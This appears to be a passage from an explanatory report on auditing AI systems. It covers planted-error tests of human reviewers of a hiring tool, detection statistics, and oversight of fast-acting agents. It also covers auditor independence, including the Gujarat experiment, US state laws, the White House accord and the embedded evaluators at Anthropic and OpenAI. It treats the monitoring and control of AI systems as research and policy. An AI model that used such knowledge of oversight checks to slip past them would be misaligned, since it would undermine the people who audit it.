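Airport security has used planted cases for decades. In threat image projection, software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Once the screener has responded, the system reveals that the threat was artificial, and the screener checks the real bag. The airport gets a continuous record of screeners' performance without anyone carrying a weapon through security, and screeners get practice at recognising objects they almost never see.

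Reviewers may also miss a larger share of the tool's mistakes because mistakes are rare in normal work. In a 2005 laboratory study, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to search cluttered images for a target. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A test in which half of the tool's recommendations are wrong could therefore make reviewers look much better than they are in normal work.

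Planted images also test only part of the job. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators got mock explosives or banned weapons through US checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests. Those tests covered the whole checkpoint, including searches of people, which planted images of bags cannot test. Similarly, a reviewer at the hiring agency might notice every planted error on the screen and still fail to act when a colleague mentions that the tool is behaving oddly.

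### Time, authority and real work

In the design review, the auditor finds that each reviewer handles about 13 cases in a seven-hour day, or about 32 minutes per case. That seems like plenty of time only if reviewers have no other duties. The auditor also traces a sample of past overrides to see whether they took effect or a manager quietly reversed them.

Incentives matter as much as formal authority. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. When they applied their documentation template to a hiring example, they also found that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The auditor can ask two people at the agency separately who would stop the tool if it went wrong, and see whether they name the same person.

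Some oversight arrangements leave people no time to intervene. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes the 2018 crash in which a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian. The car alerted its driver only 0.2 seconds before the collision, too late for any driver to take over, however well trained.

Next, the auditor watches reviewers work, noting whether they read the application before they look at the tool's score, what they do when the two seem to conflict, and whether they behave differently at the end of the day. Research offers limited help with this step. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most experiments use artificial tasks and indirect measures, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in real workplaces.

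### Planting the errors

The auditor prepares 600 test cases, of which 60 contain a wrong recommendation and 540 a sound one. Each reviewer gets five wrong and 45 sound, mixed in with about 833 real cases over the quarter. If 2% of the tool's real recommendations are wrong, the test cases raise the error rate in the cases reviewers see to only about 2.5%, so errors remain rare.

The planted errors should resemble the tool's real ones, which the auditor can find by having experts reassess past applications. The auditor should set the mix of error types before the test starts, so that the agency cannot pass by planting only obvious mistakes. Some of the sound recommendations should look unusual, so that reviewers cannot do well by overturning anything unusual.

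Every test case also needs a correct answer, which is difficult in hiring because people disagree about what a fair outcome is. *Automation bias in the AI Act* asks whether a deployer's reviewers have to accept the provider's interpretation of fairness. It concludes that, for now, expert testimony appears to be the only workable way to prove automation bias. Seeded errors can provide more direct evidence about clear mistakes, such as recommending a driver who has no licence. The auditor has two experts assess each test case separately and drops any on which they disagree, so the test does not measure how reviewers handle contested cases.

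A missed error also does not prove automation bias, since the reviewer might have made the same mistake without the tool. To test for the bias, the auditor could give some reviewers the same applications without the tool's recommendation, much as the Joint Research Centre's experiment included a group with no AI. The auditor does not need this comparison to reach a conclusion, because the criterion covers only the errors that reviewers miss, whatever the cause.

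The auditor should not plant an error in a real person's application, because that person could lose a job if the reviewer missed it. The test cases use invented applicants instead, and the agency removes them before anything reaches a client. An invented applicant could still take a real one's place on a shortlist. The agency can prevent this by adding a place to the list or by using vacancies that have closed but still look open to reviewers. The test also takes up to 320 hours of reviewers' time, which could delay real decisions.

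**Reviewers who suspect a test.** The agency tells reviewers before the quarter that some cases will be tests, but not which ones. This is fairer to staff than secret monitoring, but reviewers may take more care when they expect a test. Poor results are therefore convincing evidence that oversight is failing, while good results may overstate how well reviewers normally perform. At the end of the quarter, the auditor asks reviewers which cases they thought were tests and checks whether they guessed better than chance. The auditor also compares the time they spent on test cases with the time they spent on similar real ones.

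### Detection and false alarms

The agency's reviewers produce these results:

| | Reviewer overturns | Reviewer accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendation | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| Sound recommendation | 54 | 486 | 540 |

The detection rate is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers overturn, which is 42 ÷ 60 = 70%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound recommendations that they overturn, which is 54 ÷ 540 = 10%.

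Both numbers are needed because a reviewer could catch every error by overturning everything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which is about testing how well people work with AI, warns that scoring only the errors people catch "rewards suspicion".

Signal detection theory combines the two rates. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. The theory assumes that each recommendation raises some level of suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong recommendations usually raise more suspicion than sound ones, but not always. The reviewer overturns every recommendation that raises suspicion above a certain threshold.

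A measure called d-prime shows how well reviewers can tell wrong recommendations from sound ones:

d-prime = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.52 and 10% becomes −1.28. For the agency, d-prime is 0.52 − (−1.28), or about 1.8. A value of 0 would mean reviewers overturned wrong and sound recommendations at the same rate.

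Another measure, the response criterion, shows how willing reviewers are to overturn a recommendation:

response criterion = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

This comes to about 0.38. The positive value means that reviewers lean towards accepting what the tool recommends.

Suppose a manager told them to be much more suspicious, and they then caught 90% of errors but also overturned 30% of sound recommendations. They would easily pass the 60% criterion, but their d-prime would still be 1.8, meaning they had become no better at recognising mistakes. Because the criterion sets no limit on false alarms, the auditor reports both rates.

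If a single reviewer catches all five errors, the detection rate is 100% and its z-score is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes a standard correction, which adds 0.5 to the number caught and 1 to the total. The rate becomes 5.5 ÷ 6, or 92%. The z-score can then be calculated, but five errors are still too few for a firm conclusion about one person.

### Whether the agency passes

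Reviewers caught 42 of 60 errors, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 80%. The lower end is below 60%, so the agency fails. It would have passed if reviewers had caught two more errors.

Even this interval may be too narrow, because the 60 results are not fully independent. A careful reviewer tends to catch most of their five errors, and a careless one tends to miss several. The correlation between results from the same reviewer is about 0.1 in this test. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size:

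effective sample = 60 ÷ (1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1) = 60 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 43

With the equivalent of 43 independent errors, the interval widens to about 55% to 82%, but the agency fails with either interval. The wider interval is appropriate if clients want to know how well the agency's process would work with similar reviewers in future. If they care only about these twelve people in this quarter, the narrower interval is easier to defend.

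The agency could fairly object that its reviewers may well catch more than 60% of errors and that the test was too small to show this. If the detection rate stayed at 70%, passing would require an effective sample of about 93. At the same correlation, that means 30 errors per reviewer, or 360 in all, because each additional error given to the same reviewer adds less new information. The agency accepted a criterion that requires convincing evidence of success, so the auditor cannot relax it now. But the report should make clear that the test did not prove that the true rate is below 60%.

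The results also vary greatly by type of error:

| Planted error | Number | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends someone without a required licence | 20 | 19 |
| Overlooks experience described in unusual words | 20 | 15 |
| Confuses two applicants with the same name | 10 | 6 |
| Undervalues a foreign qualification | 10 | 2 |
| Total | 60 | 42 |

If the test had included only the first two types, the detection rate would have been 85%. Clients should worry most about the last row, because errors about foreign qualifications probably affect mainly one group of applicants. Ten cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but the agency could reasonably give reviewers a guide to foreign qualifications now.

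These differences also show the limits of d-prime. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) warns that the standard model cannot represent some patterns of suspicion, such as one with three separate peaks. Missing licences and foreign qualifications may produce very different levels of suspicion, so a single d-prime of 1.8 may describe neither well.

The parties also asked how much the results varied between reviewers. Three of the twelve reviewers caught all five errors, three caught four, four caught three, one caught two and one caught only one. A reviewer who normally catches 70% of errors would catch one or none of five about 3% of the time. Among twelve such reviewers, the chance that at least one would do this badly is 31%. The agency should therefore look at more of the lowest scorer's work before it blames that person.

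### Why the override rate misleads

Companies often cite the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers change, as evidence that oversight works. They can calculate it easily from logs without planting errors, but it does not show whether the changes were right.

Suppose 2% of the tool's 10,000 recommendations are wrong and reviewers perform as they did in the test:

| | Number | Overturned |
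|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 200 | 140 |
| Sound recommendations | 9,800 | 980 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,120 |

Only 140 of the 1,120 overrides correct a mistake, and the other 980 change a sound recommendation. Review therefore raises the number of wrong outcomes from 200 to 1,040, made up of the 980 new errors and 60 that the reviewers missed. A client who saw only the override rate of 11.2% might still be impressed.

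The agency may still have good reason to keep its reviewers. If most of the wrong overrides give an unsuitable applicant an interview, they mainly waste some time, whereas a missed error might deprive a suitable applicant of a job. The review reduces harm overall only if correcting one error prevents more harm than seven wrong overrides cause. The auditor should therefore report how many overrides helped applicants and how many hurt them.

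The same override rate could come from inattentive reviewers. If they overturned 11.2% of recommendations at random, they would catch only about 22 of the 200 errors. Perfect reviewers would overturn only 2% of recommendations. A client who demanded a higher rate would give the agency a reason to overturn sound recommendations more often.

One possible remedy is to require a second reviewer to confirm each override. If the second reviewer had the same detection and false-alarm rates and judged independently, wrong overrides would fall from 980 to 98. Corrected errors would also fall, from 140 to 98, a detection rate of 49%. The agency would make far fewer mistakes overall but do worse on the criterion.

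One good use of the override rate in the audit is to check whether reviewers treated test cases like real ones. In the test, reviewers overturned 10% of sound recommendations, so they should overturn roughly 10% or more of the recommendations in their real work. If the logs showed only 3%, the reviewers might have recognised the test cases and treated them differently.

### When AI acts faster than people

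The agency's tool waits for a reviewer, but many AI agents take a series of actions without pausing. Paul and Nandy give the example of an agent that retrieves information, scores a risk and makes a recommendation in under two seconds. They propose three kinds of oversight for such systems:

| Kind of oversight | When to use it | What the auditor can test |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves the action first | The action is irreversible | The share of planted bad actions that people block |
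| The agent acts, and a person reviews the action by a deadline | The action is reversible and the risk is moderate | The share that people reverse before harm occurs |
| A person reviews a sample | The agent otherwise works alone | Whether reviewers recognise faults in the sample and stop the cause |

For the second kind, the agency also needs to measure how many errors reviewers catch in time. Suppose it lets an agent prepare and send rejection emails, but holds each email for 24 hours. If reviewers catch 42 of 60 planted errors, but only 30 of them before the emails go out, the useful detection rate is 50%. Without the delay, it would be close to zero, although the agency could still apologise and reopen some cases.

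Reviewing only a sample of an agent's actions gives little protection to any one person affected by them. If reviewers check 5% of the actions, they can catch at most about 5% of isolated mistakes, however careful they are. Sampling can still reveal a fault that affects many cases, so the auditor should plant a recurring error and measure how long reviewers take to notice it and stop the agent.

Giving reviewers a full record of what an agent did may not help much. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies, which found that people missed small but important errors when they read a long account of an agent's steps. Displays that focused on the steps provided useful context, but could also give people a reason to trust the agent too much.

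Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time human oversight may be impractical where several AI systems interact, and suggest building limits into the systems before deployment. A company might, for example, prevent an agent from sending more than 20 rejections an hour without approval. The auditor can test this limit by giving the agent 21 rejections to send within an hour.

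## Keeping the auditor independent, competent and informed

The hiring agency has now failed on all three duties. It pays the auditor and may lose clients over these results, so it has a strong reason to want the auditor to soften them.

### Why judgement is easier to bend

Suppose the agency's managing director asks the auditor to look at the oversight test again. Reviewers missed 18 of the 60 planted errors, and eight of the missed errors concerned foreign qualifications. The director argues that three of these eight were debatable, because recruiters disagree about how a foreign diploma compares with a local one. If the auditor drops those three cases, reviewers have caught 42 of 57 errors, or 74%. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval rises from about 57% to 61%, and the agency passes.

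It would be hard to prove that the auditor had done anything wrong, because foreign qualifications are difficult to compare. If the auditor had instead lied that a log file existed, anyone with access to the storage could have found out in a minute.

The auditor may not notice the pressure. In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits*, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore (2002) blame bad audits more on unconscious bias than on fraud, and argue that this bias has the most influence when the evidence is ambiguous. An auditor who gets on well with the agency's staff and hopes for another contract may sincerely find the director's argument convincing.

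### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to reduce this pressure comes from audits of factory pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996 Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom the factory chose and paid. An audit firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

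The experiment covered 473 factories. About half stayed in the old system, and the rest entered a new one with four parts:

1. **Random assignment.** The researchers chose each factory's auditor by lot.
2. **Central payment.** Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a common fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. **Back-checks.** Engineering colleges that never audited these factories repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
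4. **A bonus for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also ran back-checks at some factories under the old system, so they could compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
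| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles, while the back-checks found that 59% did. The new system greatly reduced false reporting but did not end it, since auditors still reported far more readings just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it) than the back-checks found.

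In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. They reported more pollution at factories in the new system than at factories that had hired them directly, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad firms with good ones.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that owners of moderately dirty factories had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator ordered or threatened closure in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

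The researchers introduced the parts as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, which suggests that it helped, but they did not assign it at random. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Higher fees without back-checks would let auditors pocket the money, and back-checks without random assignment would leave auditors with a reason to build a reputation for leniency. The experiment lasted only two years, and the back-checkers might have started colluding with auditors later. The researchers tentatively put the costs at $1,300 per factory and the benefits at $7,300.

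### What could carry over to AI

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy, because it does not depend on what the auditor examines. Random assignment needs enough auditors and clients. It could work for hiring tools, which many companies build and many firms could learn to audit. It would be harder for frontier AI developers, because few organisations can audit them and an auditor needs months to understand one. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when they have to learn a client's affairs.

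A small market also makes auditors dependent on each client. The international ethics code for accountants requires safeguards when a firm gets more than 15% of its income from one listed company for two years running. An auditor that worked only for six frontier developers, and charged each the same fee, would get about 17% of its income from each. Duflo and colleagues cite evidence from credit ratings that such dependence matters. Two agencies rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors, and their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

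One argument for small markets is that if a few well-known auditors dominate, each has a valuable reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept this argument but add that recent American history suggests reputation is not enough without a regulator.

Back-checks would be easier in AI in one respect, because a company can preserve the exact version of a system for a second auditor to test, whereas a factory's emissions change from day to day. But two honest assessors often disagree, which makes softened judgements hard to detect. Suppose an auditor makes 100 judgements about the hiring agency and softens ten of them. If a second auditor repeats 20 at random, there is a 90% chance of including at least one softened judgement. But if honest assessors disagree on 20% of items anyway, the second auditor would expect four disagreements with an honest colleague and between five and six with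 this one, and that difference is too small to tell the two apart from a single audit.

The direction of the disagreements is more revealing, because honest differences should go in both directions, while softening always favours the client. Over ten audits, the honest auditor would be more lenient than the back-checker about 20 times and harsher about as often. The auditor who softens findings would be more lenient about 38 times and harsher about 18 times, which is unlikely to be chance. Whoever runs the back-checks should therefore track each auditor's results across many clients.

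The accuracy bonus is the riskiest part to copy. A pollution reading can be checked against another reading, but a bonus for agreeing with a second assessor would reward auditors for guessing what the other will say, and would penalize an auditor who alone spotted a real breach. A safer bonus would depend only on items with known answers, such as defects a supervisor had planted in a copy of the client's file.

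### The laws in Illinois and California

Lawmakers have started to regulate AI auditors but have adopted little of Gujarat's approach. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, passed as SB 315, covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 calculations. From 1 January 2028, each must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the section that requires it to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

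Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the section does not provide for back-checks or limit how long an auditor may serve. An auditor who wants next year's contract can therefore have a strong interest in the result without breaking the rule on fees.

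The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In the United States, the first four words are the usual name for the rules on auditing companies' financial statements, which do not explain how to judge whether a safeguard against biological weapons works. Several other standards would fit better:

- American accountants have separate attestation standards, which include rules for reporting on compliance with a law.
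- ISAE 3000 is not limited to financial accounts.
- The US Government Accountability Office publishes standards for auditing the performance of public programmes as well as their finances.

All three cover planning, evidence and independence, but none contains tests for AI. Until a regulator or court settles the meaning, two auditors could follow different standards and both claim to comply. An auditor should name the chosen standard in both the contract and the report.

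The auditor must also describe whether the developer has "substantially complied", a phrase the Act's definitions do not cover. A developer that publishes a report a day late has presumably still substantially complied. It is less clear whether one that runs nine of ten promised safety tests but skips the most important has done so. The auditor must separately describe "material deviations", so the report should mention the skipped test, but the auditor still has to decide whether the developer substantially complied overall. Developers also write their own frameworks, so one that promises little will find it easier to comply.

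The Act entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. However, the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict taking notes, copying and removing documents. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a thief could use an auditor's notes on a model's weaknesses. But auditing standards generally call for records detailed enough for an experienced colleague to understand what the auditor did and why. An auditor who relies on memory cannot show that a conclusion was justified, or prove later that someone pressured them to change it. One compromise is to let auditors take full notes and keep them in a sealed archive at the developer's office, with a hash of each file held elsewhere to reveal any changes.

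The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days, and the state's emergency agency and attorney general also receive a redacted copy. For each redaction, the developer has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows.

According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a California law passed in September requires a state agency to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, auditors must register before they sell or conduct audits the law covers. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register or refer a case to the attorney general. California's SB 813 concerns a framework for independent bodies that verify AI systems.

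Registered auditors may not take on an audit if they have an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They also may not seek a job with the client while the audit is under way. An earlier version of the bill would have banned them from working for the client for 12 months after the audit. Without that ban, an auditor could sign a favourable report and apply for a job with the client soon afterwards.

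A register identifies auditors, but being on it doesn't prove skill. The state exempts licensed accountants from some of the reporting and independence rules if they meet certain conditions, and leaves its accountancy board to investigate complaints against them. Accountants already have strict independence rules, but they may not know how to test a language model.

### The White House accord

The federal government has chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

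1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes problems.

The fourth layer could help auditors considerably, because an auditor who reports to independent directors can turn to them when managers object to a finding. But the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) describes the terms similarly in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

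Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to conduct outside assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality, and a firm could even assess controls it had helped to design. The gap is real, but Desai's remedy deserves scrutiny because she runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain if the rules required accreditation.

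She also argues that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance professionals know how to assess controls and evidence. The hiring audit needs both, along with a recruiter who can tell a wrong recommendation from an unusual one and a researcher who can design an experiment on reviewers.

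### Ways of giving auditors access

An independent expert who sees only what the company selects can still reach the wrong conclusion. The simplest arrangement is a document review, in which the company sends its files and answers questions. This kind of review is cheap and protects the company's secrets well, but the auditor can easily miss anything nobody mentions.

Some frontier developers have recently gone much further by giving evaluators internal access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Its stated aim is to narrow the gap between the evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

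*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

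A METR assessment published three weeks later had looser limits on redaction. METR staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free for the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers.

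METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than silent redaction, because readers know how much is missing. But they have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence that METR says could often plausibly be read in several ways. A second evaluator with the same access could at least say whether it reads the evidence the same way.

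SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not independent enough to deserve that trust. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges says that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR has.

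The last point is the most serious. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave. The criticism about social ties is harder to assess. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. For example, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models had crossed a warning threshold. A captured evaluator would be unlikely to publish that, although one disagreement does not show what METR would do if its access were at stake. Even supervisors with legal authority can become too close to the firms they oversee. In a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, David Beim found that its supervisors were too deferential to banks.

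OpenAI followed in November 2026 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. If their scopes overlap, one evaluator may catch problems that another misses.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets out what such arrangements should include:

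- **Independence:** developers do not own or govern the evaluator, have no other significant business with it, and never make payment depend on its findings.
- **Variety:** each developer uses several evaluators with different expertise, and they can say where they disagree.
- **Openness:** evaluators can publish their findings and speak directly to the company's board. Redactions go through a time-limited process and protect only critical interests such as security and privacy.
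- **Protection:** evaluators are safe from retaliation, including lawsuits, and can count on funding even after an unflattering report.
- **Access:** evaluators can see what the company's own senior risk assessors can see, except for sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

Several signatories lead organisations that carry out evaluations, so they, like Desai, have an interest in the outcome. The conditions are still specific enough for a reader to compare with a real contract.

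| Arrangement | What the auditor can see | Control over publication | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | Files the company supplies | Depends on the contract | The auditor may never learn of an omission |
| Audit under the Illinois Act | All reasonably necessary material, possibly without taking notes | The developer publishes a redacted copy | The auditor may be unable to show the evidence later |
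| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what the company's own risk assessors see | METR publishes, and Anthropic can require redactions | The company can end the arrangement |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Whatever falls within the agreed scope | Assessors publish, and OpenAI can redact and request delays | A serious problem may lie outside the scope |
| AI Evaluator Forum's conditions | The same as senior risk staff | Evaluators publish after limited redaction | Companies can decline to adopt them |

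### Central funding and accreditation

Under all of these arrangements, the auditor's income still depends partly on the company's goodwill. Even an unpaid evaluator may fear losing the access on which its reputation depends. A central fund would solve part of the problem. Developers would pay a levy into it, and an independent body would appoint auditors and pay them from the fund. American bank supervision works roughly like this, since national banks pay fees to a federal regulator that assigns its own examiners.

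A fund shifts the power to pressure auditors from the developer to whoever runs the fund. Officials could appoint auditors who suit the government of the day, or set fees so low that nobody can afford to do the work properly. If the fund is voluntary, a developer can also stop paying after a bad report. Advance payments covering several years would weaken that threat, and a legal duty to pay would remove it.

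Accreditation is a way to check that auditors are competent. A recognised body examines an audit organisation's skills, methods and impartiality, and periodically re-examines them. The international standard ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) already sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, but no comparable standard is well established for auditors who test whether human oversight works.

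The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) starts with the people who provide assurance. It proposes a group of experts and organisations to draw up a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and guidance on the information that assurance providers need. These would prepare for professional certification. Accrediting whole firms is harder while the standards they would have to meet are immature.

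Badly designed accreditation could make audits worse. Large consultancies can afford to prepare the paperwork, while a small group that is very good at breaking AI systems may not bother. Desai also warns that an expensive process could exclude smaller developers. A practical examination would be fairer to small firms than an inspection of their manuals. For example, the accrediting body could give each applicant a technical file and a set of logs containing 30 planted faults, and publish how many faults of each kind the applicant found.

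### Who checks the auditors

Accreditation shows what an auditor is able to do, but someone has to inspect finished audits to see what it does for paying clients. In 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and most others at least once every three years. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the working papers and question the auditors who did the work.

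In 2024 the inspectors found that 39% of the audits they reviewed lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion, down from 46% the year before. At the four largest US firms, the figure was 20%. The rate across all audits is probably lower, because inspectors choose many cases that look risky. A deficient audit also does not mean that the company's accounts were wrong. But these firms had detailed standards and long experience, and they knew they would be inspected. New AI auditors have none of these advantages, so they are unlikely to do better.

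Inspection works only if the auditor has kept a record. An inspector who wanted to know why the three foreign-qualification cases disappeared from the hiring test would look for the experts' original answers, the date of the change and the reason for it. If the developer had stopped the auditor from taking notes, there might be nothing to inspect. Inspectors also need a right to see confidential evidence, and a contract between developer and auditor could easily leave that right out.

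### Terms for the hiring audit

No regulator appoints or inspects the auditor of the hiring tool, so the parties have to write some of these protections into the contract. The agency and its main clients agree on six terms before the quarter begins:

1. The clients choose the auditor from firms that have no other business with the agency.
2. The appointment lasts three years, and the agency cannot end it without the clients' consent.
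3. The agency pays the full fee for each year in advance to a solicitor, who releases it when the auditor delivers the report, whatever the conclusion.
4. A second auditor repeats a random 20% of the judgements, without seeing the first auditor's ratings.
5. The auditor keeps complete notes, with codes in place of applicants' names.
6. The auditor records every request to change a criterion, a test case or a result, and the clients can read that record.

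The back-checks add to the cost. Three years is long enough for the auditor to become friendly with the agency's staff, so a different person at the audit firm leads the work each year.

These terms make the director's request about the three foreign-qualification cases much easier to handle. Two experts had agreed on the correct answers before the test, so the auditor keeps the cases and records the request. If the director produces new evidence that an answer was wrong, the auditor has experts re-examine all 60 planted errors, including the 42 that reviewers caught, because re-examining only the 18 they missed could raise the agency's score but not lower it.

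## Writing an opinion that readers will not over-read

The contract helps the auditor keep the results intact, but the agency's clients could still misread them. A client who hears that an auditor has "checked human oversight" may assume the tool no longer rejects the wrong people. Financial auditors have struggled with this kind of misunderstanding for half a century.

### The expectation gap

Carl Liggio, a lawyer at the accounting firm Arthur Young & Company, wrote about an "expectation gap" in 1974. According to ACCA's *Closing the expectation gap in audit* (2019), he meant the difference between what accountants expect of their own performance and what users of accounts expect of it.

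Porter (1993) compared what society expects of auditors with what it thinks they achieve. Quick's review of the research, *The audit expectation gap*, describes how Porter divided the difference into parts. The shares below are Porter's estimates from a survey in New Zealand, and the examples apply her categories to hiring tools.

| Part of the gap | Meaning | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deficient standards | People reasonably expect work that no rule requires | 50% | Checking for age bias, which New York's law leaves out |
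| Unreasonable expectations | People expect more than auditors can reasonably deliver | 34% | Guaranteeing that no applicant is wrongly rejected |
| Deficient performance | People think auditors do their existing duties badly | 16% | Signing without opening the sampled files |

If these shares are roughly right, half the gap would remain even if readers had no unreasonable expectations and auditors followed every rule. The estimates depend on who decides which expectations are reasonable, and they come from financial audits in one country. For AI, where few standards exist, the share in the first row could well be larger.

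ACCA, a professional body for accountants, divides the gap differently. Its "knowledge gap" is the difference between what the public thinks auditors do and what they actually do. The "performance gap" is between what auditors do and what the rules require, and the "evolution gap" is between what the rules require and what the public wants. Unlike Porter, ACCA does not treat any of the public's wishes as unreasonable.

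ACCA also surveyed 11,000 people in 11 countries. Only 34% picked the correct description of an auditor's role from four options. In the UK only 25% did, the same as random guessing would produce. The question was hard because the wrong answers differed from the right one mainly in having auditors "verify" accounts instead of giving an opinion on them. More worryingly, 55% agreed that companies would not fail if auditors did their job properly.

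Accountants have sometimes used such results to dismiss complaints about their work. ACCA rejects this, because a person can misunderstand audits and still be right that auditors should do more.

### Whether explanations help

Quick found 88 relevant articles. He reports that the most common gap concerns fraud, which the public expects auditors to detect. He says auditors can respond by explaining their work better, through education or longer reports, or by changing the work to meet more of the public's expectations.

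Longer reports do affect readers. Hatherly, Innes and Brown (1991) found that an expanded report changed the perceptions of British business students, and Miller, Reed and Strawser (1990) found that a new American report format altered loan officers' views on some issues. But such changes do not necessarily make readers' views more accurate. In a German experiment, Gold, Gronewold and Pott (2012) compared the full standard report with a version containing only the opinion and found that the added explanations did not narrow the gap.

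Educating readers has a similar problem. Kumari, Ajward and Dissabandara studied undergraduates in Sri Lanka and found that only an advanced auditing course narrowed the gap, mainly by reducing unreasonable expectations. The agency's clients will not have taken such a course when they read a report on a hiring tool.

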